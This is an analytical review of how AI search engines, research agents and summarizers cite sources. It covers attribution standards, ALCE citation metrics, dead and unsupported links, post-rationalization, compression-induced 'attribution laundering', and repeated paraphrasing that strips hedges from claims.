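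Comparing released versions would still leave some doubt about the cause, because developers change many things between stages. A more decisive test would be to train two copies of the same early version on the same data, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model that doesn't penalize hedges. If only the first copy began to strengthen other people's claims, that would show that preference training against hedges is a cause.

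## Whether citations support their sentences

Dropping a hedge does less harm when readers can easily find the original wording, which is one reason for AI search engines and research assistants to cite their sources. But a citation helps only if the source exists, the link leads to it, and its text supports the sentence.

### The attribution standard

People can disagree about whether a source supports a sentence, so measuring support requires a definition. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A system must provide one or more passages, P, along with its sentence, s. The sentence is attributable to P if a typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

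In one of their examples, the sentence gives George Harrison's age as 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives only his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968. The sentence counts as supported because a listener can work out his age from the dates. "He was 25 years old" cannot be tested alone because it does not identify the person or the occasion. Annotators therefore first check that they can interpret a sentence, using the preceding conversation to fill in such details, and then judge whether the passage supports it.

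Under this standard, a sentence passes if it accurately repeats its source, even if the source is wrong, so the quality of the source has to be checked separately. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, and a detection program classified about 16% of the distinct sources they cited as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, but if the figure is roughly right, readers who follow a citation will sometimes find text written by another model, which may have dropped hedges from its own sources.

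Whether the standard allows a dropped hedge depends on the listener. If a trial report says that a drug may prevent migraines, a strict listener would reject "According to the report, the drug prevents migraines", but a casual listener might accept it.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues had people check the citations of commercial AI search engines in 2023, but such checks are expensive to repeat. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated these checks in a benchmark called ALCE. A model answers a question from retrieved passages of 100 words each and cites up to three of them per sentence. An entailment model then checks whether the cited passages support the sentence.

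Let φ(text, s) be 1 if the entailment model judges that the text entails sentence s, and 0 if it does not. If C is the set of passages that s cites, the rules are:

- The citation recall of s is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the rest of C joined together, s) = 1.
- The citation precision of c is 1 if the recall of s is 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

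An answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences, and its citation precision is the average over its citations.

A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage does not fully support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. Two passages that each support the whole sentence both count as relevant, because readers may want more than one source for an important claim. But if one passage supports the whole sentence, another that supports only half of it counts as irrelevant, although many readers would find it useful.

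Citations count toward precision only if the sentence meets the recall requirement, meaning that its cited passages together support it. When they don't, no smaller set of them should support it either, so none of the citations could meet the definition of irrelevant. Without the recall requirement, every citation in an unsupported sentence would get full credit.

*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) shows that small departures from these rules affect the results. An earlier version of Mody's program gave credit to a citation that supported its sentence on its own, even when the cited passages joined together did not. Correcting this lowered average precision on one set of questions from 0.562 to 0.509. The correction would have changed nothing if φ measured logical entailment exactly, because adding text to a passage cannot remove what it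 already implies. But φ is only an estimate, because extra text can make a trained model miss what a passage implies, and Mody's program also cut off long inputs.

One system can also score higher than another on correctness but lower on citations. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer open-ended questions from memory, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers covered more of the expected points than answers written from retrieved passages (18.6% versus 12.0%), but their citation recall was much lower (15.5% versus 51.1%). Conversely, a system that just copies and cites the top search result gets almost perfect citation scores, even if it answers little of the question.

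### A worked example

Suppose that a model answers a question about an invented migraine drug in three sentences.

| Sentence | Cited passages |
|---|---|
| The trial included 400 adults. | A: "We enrolled 400 adults." B: "Migraine often runs in families." |
| The drug reduces migraine attacks. | C: "The drug may reduce migraine attacks." |
| It costs less than older drugs. | None |

A strict scorer gives the sentence about the trial a recall of 1 because passage A supports it. Passage B is irrelevant because it does not support the sentence and A is enough without it. The sentence about migraine attacks gets 0 because "may reduce" does not entail "reduces". Passage C therefore gets no credit. The sentence about cost gets 0 because it has no citation.

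Recall = (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1/3

Precision = (A: 1 + B: 0 + C: 0) / 3 = 1/3

Now suppose that the entailment model overlooks the word "may". The sentence about migraine attacks passes, and so does its citation.

Recall = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3

Precision = (A: 1 + B: 0 + C: 1) / 3 = 2/3

Overlooking one hedge doubles both scores. A system can also raise its precision by citing less. Without the citation to passage C, strict precision would rise to 1/2 and recall would stay at 1/3. Neither measure covers omissions, so the answer would score the same if it left out a serious side effect mentioned in passage A.

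### How well automatic scorers agree with people

Gao and colleagues' scorer agreed with human judgments on 85.1% of recall decisions (Cohen's κ = 0.70) and 77.6% of precision decisions (κ = 0.53). Part of the disagreement arose because the human annotators accepted partial support.

The automatic scorer and people agreed more closely on averages than on individual decisions. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 75.3% according to the scorer and 74.7% according to people, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. These errors cancel out less when a system is selected for high scores. In another test, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the program kept the one with the highest automatic recall. This improved recall by 8.6 percentage points according to the scorer, but only 4.6 according to people.

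Newer scorers have not clearly done better, although the tasks differ. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, used GPT-5 mini to classify citation errors in research reports. Its labels matched human labels for 76% of 50 sentences (κ = 0.62), while two people labelling the same sentences had a κ of 0.71. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested HallOumi, a classifier built to check AI-generated text against sources, on 100 statements from medical search summaries. It agreed with human coders on 81% (κ = 0.61). In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders considered the statement supported and HallOumi did not, so its support rate for this sample was 13 percentage points lower than theirs.

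Errors of this size matter most when a system's citations are good. Suppose the sources support 90% of a system's sentences, and a scorer misjudges 15% of the supported sentences and 15% of the unsupported ones. The scorer would correctly accept 76.5% of all sentences and wrongly accept another 1.5%, for a measured support rate of 78%. The share of unsupported sentences would appear to be 22% instead of 10%.

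A scorer can also match human judgments on most sentences and still miss every lost hedge. If 5 sentences in 100 turn "may" into "does" and the scorer accepts all five, it can still match human judgments on the other 95. These agreement figures are therefore weak evidence that an answer with a high citation score kept the uncertainty in its sources.

### Four ways a citation can fail

A citation can fail in four ways that require different checks:

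1. The source does not exist.
2. The source exists, but the link is dead or leads to the wrong page.
3. The link works, but the source does not support the sentence.
4. The source supports the sentence, but the model did not rely on it.

Invented sources are the easiest to catch. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems, mostly models from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links did not open. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, the systems invented 3.0% to 13.3% of their links. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but this is doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

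The two research agents in the test together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a simple search. The difference comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its links and supplied almost three quarters of the agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

Rao and colleagues also tested three models on questions from 32 fields. In health care and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they gave the models a tool for checking links before finishing an answer, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for all three. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, but in a sample of these, most opened in a real browser or led to sites that blocked automated visits.

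Developers can therefore fix most dead links easily, but a working link can still lead to the wrong source. A BBC/EBU toolkit on news assistants lists one such error, incorrect attribution of syndicated content, which can happen when one outlet republishes another's story. A model that replaces a dead link after writing its sentence may also choose a page that covers the topic without supporting the claim.

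The fourth failure, which checking the source does not reveal, is citing a document that supports a claim but did not influence it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Faithfulness in this sense differs from a summary's fidelity to its source. A model might state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then look for a document that agrees. The citation would be correct, but the claim would have come from the model's memory. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

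Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents, would cite a passage just because it contained a phrase from the answer. The model first answered questions and cited Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that it had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to a different passage without any supporting facts, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage for that phrase in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had considered the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

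Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that it added after deciding on its answer. Adding "Emperor penguin" to a relevant passage about penguins may also make the passage seem to give some support, so the model could have cited it out of carelessness rather than because the answer came from memory. Random passages are a cleaner test, and the model cited those much less often. The experiment covers only one model, Command R+. It is good evidence that this model sometimes cites a passage for containing the right words, but weak evidence about how often models post-rationalize.

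Post-rationalization may not matter to someone who only wants to confirm a fact, because the source does confirm it. It matters more for disputed claims. A model that settles on an answer before looking for sources will tend to cite sources that agree with that answer, and the reader may take the agreement as independent evidence.

### Research reports with many citations

AI research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports on 130 questions from two benchmarks. A program matched each sentence with its citations and opened the links. A judge model then decided whether each page covered the sentence's topic and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows eight of the models.

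| Model | Link works (%) | Page on topic (%) | Facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

A reader who only clicks a few links to see whether they look relevant would find little wrong with most of these reports. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than their predecessors.

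The support rates are probably somewhat too low. Onweller and colleagues scored each source separately, so if two sources each supported half of a sentence, both would fail. ALCE would combine the sources and count the sentence as supported. A citation at the end of a passage also applied to all the uncited sentences before it, even if some of them were the model's own comments. The judge marked uncertain cases as unsupported. The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support test had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it. The large gap between relevance and support is more credible than any single percentage.

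More searching made citations less likely to support the facts they accompanied. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on two models' tool calls, which are steps such as running a search or opening a page. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% throughout.

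Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Alternatively, a model may make fewer and simpler claims after two searches, and these may be easier to support. The paper does not report how many citations each percentage is based on, so a single step, such as GPT-5.4's fall from 37.2% to 16.7% between 100 and 150 calls, deserves little weight. But support declined in both models at almost every step, so the overall decline is unlikely to be noise.

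Hirsch and colleagues looked for the origin of such errors in three open-source research systems. These systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher finds and shortens web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers compared samples of each agent's sentences with the material that the agent had received, and sorted the errors into four types:

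- The agent's material does not support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The sentence has no citation, although its material did.
- The sentence has some of the citations it needs, but not all.

Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences, and the researcher agent made them in 71%. Combining several sources therefore seems to be much harder than summarizing one, although the systems also used different models for different agents.

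AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the final report. About 31% of these were claims that its material did not support. Most of the others were citation mistakes, where the orchestrator had support for a sentence but did not cite it completely. These should be easier to fix than unsupported claims because the system already has the missing source. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes, raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points without making the reports worse, a modest gain given the number of errors.

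### Google's AI Overviews

Far more people encounter citations in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, than in research reports. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) divided Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. In most of these cases, the pages left out the information. Pages from more credible sites were not much more likely to support the claims that cited them, so readers cannot rely on a site's reputation to judge whether a citation supports its claim.

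A test by the AI company Oumi for *The New York Times* produced a much higher figure. Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on a benchmark of factual questions. The Overviews were accurate in 85% of cases when Google used Gemini 2 and 91% after it switched to Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Land. But the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3, The Decoder reports. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

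One possible reason is that Gemini 3 has memorized more facts and relies less on the pages it cites, which would be a form of post-rationalization. Another is that Google changed how it selects the links. Oumi's test does not distinguish between these explanations.

The 11% and 56% figures could both be right, because Xu and colleagues counted single claims, while Oumi counted whole answers and failed an answer if any part lacked support. At a rate of 11% per claim, about 56% of answers with seven independent claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. This calculation doesn't show that the two results agree, since the tests used different questions and methods. Oumi also develops HallOumi, the classifier that rejected too many supported medical statements. If Oumi used HallOumi in this test, 56% is probably too high.

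*Does the Citation Matter?* identified 24,060 statements in Google's Overviews for medical searches but could score only 12,175, because some of the others had no citation and some cited pages were unavailable. A support rate for the scored statements therefore covers only about half of the total, whereas ALCE's citation recall would count an uncited statement as a failure. One Overview said to keep a child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages gave. A reader could easily have assumed that the advice came from the links beside it.

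### News assistants

In news, how often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to how accurate its answers are. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots, which cited at least one link in 84.7% to 98.3% of their answers. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but was accurate in 93.7% of its answers, while GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% and was accurate in 85.0%. The study found no significant correlation between citation and accuracy, though six chatbots are too few to rule one out.

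*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports on 22 questions that its staff put to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. Several also presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Citing the correct government page would not prevent this overgeneralization, because a reader would have to open the page to learn that the rule was local.

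The most widely quoted figures come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers and problems with sourcing in 31%. The EBU was still using these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

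The 31% covers many kinds of sourcing problem, including sources that readers cannot easily reach, so it is not comparable with the rates of unsupported claims in search. Gemini also had a large effect on the overall result. The EBU (2025) reported significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the average rate for the other three was about 35%.

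The EBU noted some improvement since an earlier BBC test, so the figures may already be out of date. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, also from 2025, tested eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news.

### Linking summary sentences to their sources

In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) point out that intelligence analysts cannot report anything without knowing where it came from. In experiments from 2023, the researchers took finished summaries and tried to find the text that supported each sentence.

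Researchers compared two methods of finding the source sentences that support a summary sentence. One used an entailment model, and the other used embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, to choose the source sentences closest in meaning. Three analysts judged the results for 30 sentences from human-written summaries and preferred the embedding method. Entailment models have trouble with this task because a summary sentence often combines facts from several places, so no single source sentence entails all of it. Showing the analysts three candidate sentences instead of one also seemed to help.

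The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write summaries both directly from the documents and by paraphrasing sentences that another program had copied from them. The paraphrased summaries were easier to trace for news reports, reports on cyber threats and messages about disasters. The analysts found full support for at least 74% of the sentences in the paraphrased summaries of news and cyber reports, and for 59% in those of disaster messages.

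Part of this advantage comes from the design. For the paraphrased news extracts, the method had to search only the extract, typically about five sentences long, and it showed the analysts three of its sentences. Finding the right sentence among five is much easier than finding it in a set of ten articles. But a real system could have the same advantage by saving the extract and showing it to the reader next to the summary.

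Cyber security specialists also found full support for more of the cyber sentences than analysts without that background did. A specialist may recognize that two technical terms refer to the same attack when a general reader would not. Rashkin and colleagues' "typical listener" standard doesn't distinguish between these readers, so a support rate measured with experts may overstate how much support the summary's readers would find.

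## Citations to sources that were compressed first

In many systems that answer questions from documents, a citation leads to a shortened version of the source, not to the source itself. Such a system typically works in four steps:

1. A search program retrieves passages that may answer the question.
2. A compressor shortens them by copying some sentences, deleting words or writing a summary.
3. A language model reads the shortened text as a list of numbered pieces and writes an answer.
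4. The model adds a number after each sentence to cite the piece that supports it.

The citation number identifies a piece of the shortened text, not a passage in the original. If the compressor copied that piece, a program can easily record where it came from. If the compressor wrote a new sentence, there may be no record of which passages it was based on.

Suppose a trial report says a drug "may reduce" migraine attacks, but the compressor's summary says it "reduces" them. The answer then repeats "reduces" and cites the summary, which supports the claim even though the report does not. Nobody can find the error by comparing the answer with the summary, because the compressor introduced it.

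Mody uses the term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with a compressor's text as evidence that the original sources support a claim. In one example, a model answers that Virginia has 34 state parks and cites a document with the same figure. The figure may well be right, but a reader cannot check it from the citation because the cited document is the compressor's own summary, which has no link to a source. In another example, a model answers that the retrieved documents do not mention a killer's identity and cites a summary that makes the same claim. A reader would need everything the search retrieved to check this.

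### Two scores for one citation

Mody compared five ways of shortening text against leaving it at full length. The tests used 944 ambiguous factual questions from the ASQA benchmark and 976 questions about research papers from the QASPER benchmark. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, generated all the answers. An entailment model then scored citation precision twice, once against the text given to Qwen and once against the original passages.

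The second score requires a link from each piece of shortened text to its source. The methods that copied whole sentences or passages saved these links. For summaries and pruned text, a program looked for them by finding the ten source sentences worded most similarly to each piece. The entailment model then kept each sentence that implied the whole piece on its own. If no sentence did, a citation to that piece scored zero.

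The table shows the ASQA results with each compressor limited to a quarter of the original text. "Answers found" is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

| Method | Text kept | Answers found | Precision against shortened text | Precision against originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Keep the top-ranked passages | 20% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
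| Copy the most relevant sentences | 26% | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Copy sentences and merge near-duplicates | 26% | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Write a summary (RECOMP) | 8% | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Delete words (LLMLingua-2) | 26% | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Citations produced from RECOMP's summaries scored highest when checked against the shortened text but nearly lowest on the other score. A developer who used only the first score would conclude that summarizing had improved citations from 0.51 to 0.86. On QASPER, RECOMP's two scores were 0.55 and 0.06.

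Citations to copied sentences kept most of their precision on ASQA at every size. Precision was 0.51 with the full passages, 0.43 to 0.49 when the text was cut to between a half and a tenth of the original, and 0.42 at about a twentieth. Scores were poor even without compression, so it explains little of the failure. The share of expected answers found fell further, from 0.34 with the full passages to 0.15 with the fewest copied sentences.

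RECOMP found 29% of the expected answers with 8% of the text, while copied sentences found only 19% with 11%. So when space is very tight, a summary can be much more useful than copied sentences to the model that writes the answer, even though the summary's citations are harder to trace.

### How much of the gap is error

Failure to recover source sentences could account for much of the 0.74 gap between RECOMP's two scores, so the gap does not mean that 74% of its citations were false. On average, the program recovered a source sentence for only 41% of the pieces in a summary. If citations to the other 59% scored zero and the rest did as well as before, this alone would lower precision from 0.86 to about 0.35.

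Some of those failures are probably errors by the program, not by RECOMP, because it can fail to match a summary sentence to its source when the sentence combines several source sentences or is a close paraphrase that shares few words with the original.

The measured score of 0.12 is lower still, which is odd because a source sentence that implies the summary must also imply any answer the summary implies. The drop from 0.35 to 0.12 suggests that Qwen tended to cite the pieces that were hardest to trace, that some sentences needed several pieces and the program recovered only one, or that the entailment model contradicted itself. Mody notes that the measurements cannot separate the effects of compression, recovery and scoring.

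The same entailment model recovered the sources and scored them, so its mistakes could also compound. To check, Mody rescored answers to 100 questions from each benchmark with a larger entailment model. When the larger model was used for both recovery and scoring for RECOMP on ASQA, the scores were 0.78 and 0.14. The gap is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, but the check used the same word-matching search and still required one sentence to imply the whole piece. The two models' verdicts on individual sources also differed often, matching on only about half of 1,000 candidate sentences for pruned text on QASPER.

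No human judges checked the scores, and a stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B might cite its sources differently. The high score is clearly the wrong one to rely on, because it involves no comparison with the sources. But the low score is a poor estimate of how often the sources supported the answers, and the true share is probably higher.

LLMLingua-2's low score has a simpler cause. Mody's program did not record the original position of each remaining word, although it could have, because LLMLingua-2 only deletes words. Recording these positions could restore many of the links to the original text, but a sentence with missing words may still mislead.

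Ordinary activity logs would not be enough to trace a claim to its source. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that research agents' logs record searches, retrieved papers and code, but not which passage supports which claim.

### Saving the links before writing

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes a system that saves those links before it writes a summary. It summarizes several news articles about the same event in six steps:

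1. A language model splits each article into short claims that make sense on their own, and copies the words that support each claim. A program finds those words in the article and saves their position. If it cannot find them, it discards the claim.
2. The system groups claims that seem equivalent, after an entailment model confirms that they imply each other. Each group keeps the links of all its claims.
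3. Another model looks for claims that contradict each other.
4. The system selects groups of claims that are important, well supported and not repetitive.
5. A language model rewrites the selected claims as a summary and ends each sentence with the numbers of the groups it used.
6. An entailment model checks whether the linked words support each sentence and every separate fact in it. The system tries up to twice to repair a sentence that fails, then drops it.

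In Guan's example, several articles cover a drug recall. Three give it the same official classification, so one sentence in the summary can cite all three. But the articles give different causes. The company blamed an outside solvent supplier, while investigators traced the contamination to the company's own Ohio plant. The system marked these claims as a conflict. A model that summarized the same articles directly mentioned only the supplier.

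The design guarantees that every sentence in the summary leads to at least one specific stretch of source text. This holds even when the models make mistakes, because a program looks up the saved positions and drops any sentence without a valid number. It does not guarantee that the source text supports the sentence. Guan lists five ways in which support can fail:

| What goes wrong | Measured rate |
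|---|---|
| The claim misreads the words it came from | 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering |
| The model adds the wrong name, time or place when making a claim stand alone | 12% |
| The program finds the same words in the wrong part of the article | 4% |
| The system groups claims that mean different things | 3% |
| The entailment model wrongly accepts a sentence | Not measured directly |

For the last failure, Guan reports how well a model detected contradictions. Of the pairs it flagged, 81% were real contradictions, and it found 65% of all the real contradictions. These figures do not give the error rate of the separate model that checks whether the sources support the finished sentences.

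A lost hedge would usually be a failure of the first kind. For example, the claim might be that a drug "reduces" attacks when the copied words are "may reduce". The link still works, but the model that writes the summary receives only the claims, so it cannot restore the "may". The final check might catch the change. If it does not, a reader who follows the link will still see the original wording. Guan's tests do not count lost hedges separately.

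The guarantee also covers only sentences that appear in the summary. If the system leaves out a study's main limitation, every remaining sentence can still have a valid link.

### What the human study found

Three graduate students judged 255 claims from each of three systems. They saw each claim with only the source text it cited, and they did not know which system had produced the claim.

| System | Claims fully supported | Average time to check a claim |
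|---|---|---|
| A model that summarizes directly and cites passages | 68% | 31 seconds |
| Attribute First, which selects short stretches of source text before writing | 82% | 14 seconds |
| Guan's system | 89% | 9 seconds |

Every claim from Guan's system had passed its automatic check, but 11% were not fully supported. The system's lead of 7 percentage points over Attribute First is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13 points based on 255 claims from each system.

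Most of the time saved came from citing short stretches of text instead of passages, which any system could do. That change saved 17 seconds, and Guan's system saved another 5. The students could not open the rest of an article, so they could not notice a qualification in another paragraph. Checking the rest of the article for one would take more than nine seconds.

The main benefit of saving the links early is that every sentence has a citation. Guan also tested a version that was identical except that it added citations after writing, and 11% of its sentences had none. Its citation precision was 79%, compared with 84% for the full system, so saving the links early did not account for most of the accuracy.

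Grouping equivalent claims had a larger effect when several articles supported the same statement. In a test with supplied statements, the system found 64% of the supporting articles with grouping and 31% without it. Attribute First found 38%. On another set of 245 news stories, the system's summaries gave both sides of 61% of known conflicts and named a correct source for each side, compared with 18% for direct summaries. Nearly two in five conflicts still went unreported, so a summary that mentions no disagreement is weak evidence that the sources agree.

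The system costs about eight times as much as a direct summary and takes 75 seconds instead of 10. Guan calculates that it saves time overall once a reader checks three claims, because each check takes 22 seconds less. Someone who only skims the summary would gain much less. The tests covered only English news, where claims often describe simple events. Scientific findings with several qualifications may be harder to split into short claims.

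### Copying and rewriting

People tend to find rewritten answers more useful and copied ones easier to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 people evaluate answers to 480 questions. The answers ranged from lists of source excerpts to freely written text. People rated the freer answers up to 200% higher for usefulness, but the share of fully supported sentences fell by as much as half, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long. Rewording quotations alone added more than 40% to the checking time.

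People rated usefulness from 1 to 3, so a 200% rise would take an average from the lowest possible score to the highest. The 200% must therefore come from a rescaled score or an extreme case, and the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

Copying hurt answers most when a question required reasoning. When asked whether two films had directors from the same country, a system that quoted its sources listed facts about both films and their directors but didn't answer the question. A system that could draw conclusions replied "No" and named the directors' countries.

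Rewriting can also remove qualifications. In an answer about diabetes from Worledge and colleagues, one quotation says patients get a blood test "at least twice a year, or as often as he recommends", where "he" is the doctor. The rewritten answer keeps the twice-yearly minimum but omits the doctor's discretion. Many people would prefer the rewritten answer because it condenses nine quotations into four sentences.

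However, when a model first chose quotations and then rewrote them, 95% to 100% of its citations supported at least one claim in their sentence. The share was much lower for systems that could look for sources after writing. This test is looser than Mody's, because a citation could pass without helping to support the whole sentence, but the result suggests that rewriting a saved quotation does not have to break its link to the source.

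Even a copied sentence can mislead outside its original context. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examined 1,600 news summaries from 16 older systems that copied text. About 30% had at least one problem. In one summary, the first sentence was about most climbers failing to reach the top of Everest. The next started with "That's why" and described an Indian army team's plan to collect rubbish there. The summary had left out the sentence about climbers leaving rubbish behind. Most of the problems were milder, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to. At most 5% of the summaries had a pronoun or connecting word that pointed to the wrong thing.

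Newer compressors can also separate a sentence from the information that explains it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, tested six of them on questions that require two linked facts. With 30% of the text left, the compressors dropped the sentence needed to interpret the answer in 32% to 60% of the cases where they kept the sentence containing the answer. This happens because these methods mostly score the importance of each piece of text separately, without checking whether it depends on another. A sentence that limits a finding could disappear in the same way, although these tests looked for missing facts, not missing limitations.

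Hu and colleagues trained a small classifier to find removed sentences that the remaining text depended on and put them back. On one benchmark, this raised a model's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and increased the share of text kept from 30% to only 31%. Missing context also seems to be much rarer when a system copies excerpts from one page at a time. Hirsch and colleagues found it in 3.8% of such excerpts in one research system and 6.4% in another.

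It may be best to copy source text in the early steps and rewrite only at the end. Only a program reads the intermediate text, so it doesn't need to read well. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent that drafts its reports from original quotations instead of repeated paraphrases. Hirsch and colleagues improved citation recall and raised citation precision by 3 to 7 percentage points with changes that included replacing notes with original excerpts.

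Copied sentences take up more space than summaries. In Mody's ASQA test, copied sentences cut the average input to the answering model from 798 tokens (words or parts of words) to 277, while RECOMP's summaries cut it to 127. For a medical or legal question, a link to the original wording seems worth the extra 150 tokens. A system that must fit hundreds of documents into a limited space may have to use summaries, but it should then save the supporting quotations separately so that a reader can still open them.

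## Repeated rewriting and agent memory

AI systems often rewrite text several times before anyone reads it. A research agent may summarize a web page, turn the summary into notes and write a report from the notes. A personal assistant may store a remark for months and reword it each time it updates its memory. Each step works only from the output of the previous one, so if one step drops a hedge, later steps usually can't restore it.

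### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase their own output, for up to five rounds, and compared every version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of radiology sentences with raised certainty grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth paraphrases, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed. For scientific sentences, both shares changed mostly in the first paraphrase and then levelled off.

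If each paraphrase had a 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, whatever had happened before, five paraphrases would affect 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of sentences. The measured 40% is well below that, probably because sentences differ in how easily they change. Belem and colleagues chose only half of the radiology sentences for containing a hedge or similar marker, and plain observations have little room to become more certain. Suppose that only half of the sentences can gain certainty at all. A rate of 20% overall is then a rate of 40% among those, and the share affected after five paraphrases is

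0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 46%

This is already close to the measured figure, and other factors could explain the remaining difference. A sentence that one paraphrase strengthens and a later one weakens can count as unchanged, because each version is compared with the original. Some of the initial 20% may also be errors by the judge, which would not accumulate as real changes do.

The one-sided growth in radiology also has a plausible explanation. Once a paraphrase has deleted "possibly", the next one has no sign of the doubt, but a hedge that a paraphrase adds can be deleted in the next round. Increases in certainty would then accumulate while decreases stayed level.

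It is less clear why the scientific sentences stopped changing. Belem and colleagues point out that the radiology sentences had 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific ones, so they had more left to lose after the first round. Part of that difference probably comes from how the radiology sentences were selected.

### Earlier tests of rewriting chains

Research on other properties of text suggests another reason for the plateau. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites and tracked their toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. They then fitted a line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

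final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is close to 0, chains end near the same value wherever they begin. Perez and colleagues call this end point an attractor. They found weaker attraction with more constrained instructions, such as rephrasing, than with open-ended ones. If scientific paraphrasing has an attractor for certainty, such as the tone of ordinary academic prose, the first paraphrase might bring most sentences close to it, and later paraphrases would then change little. Nobody has measured such an attractor, and for this explanation to hold, radiology sentences would have to approach theirs more slowly.

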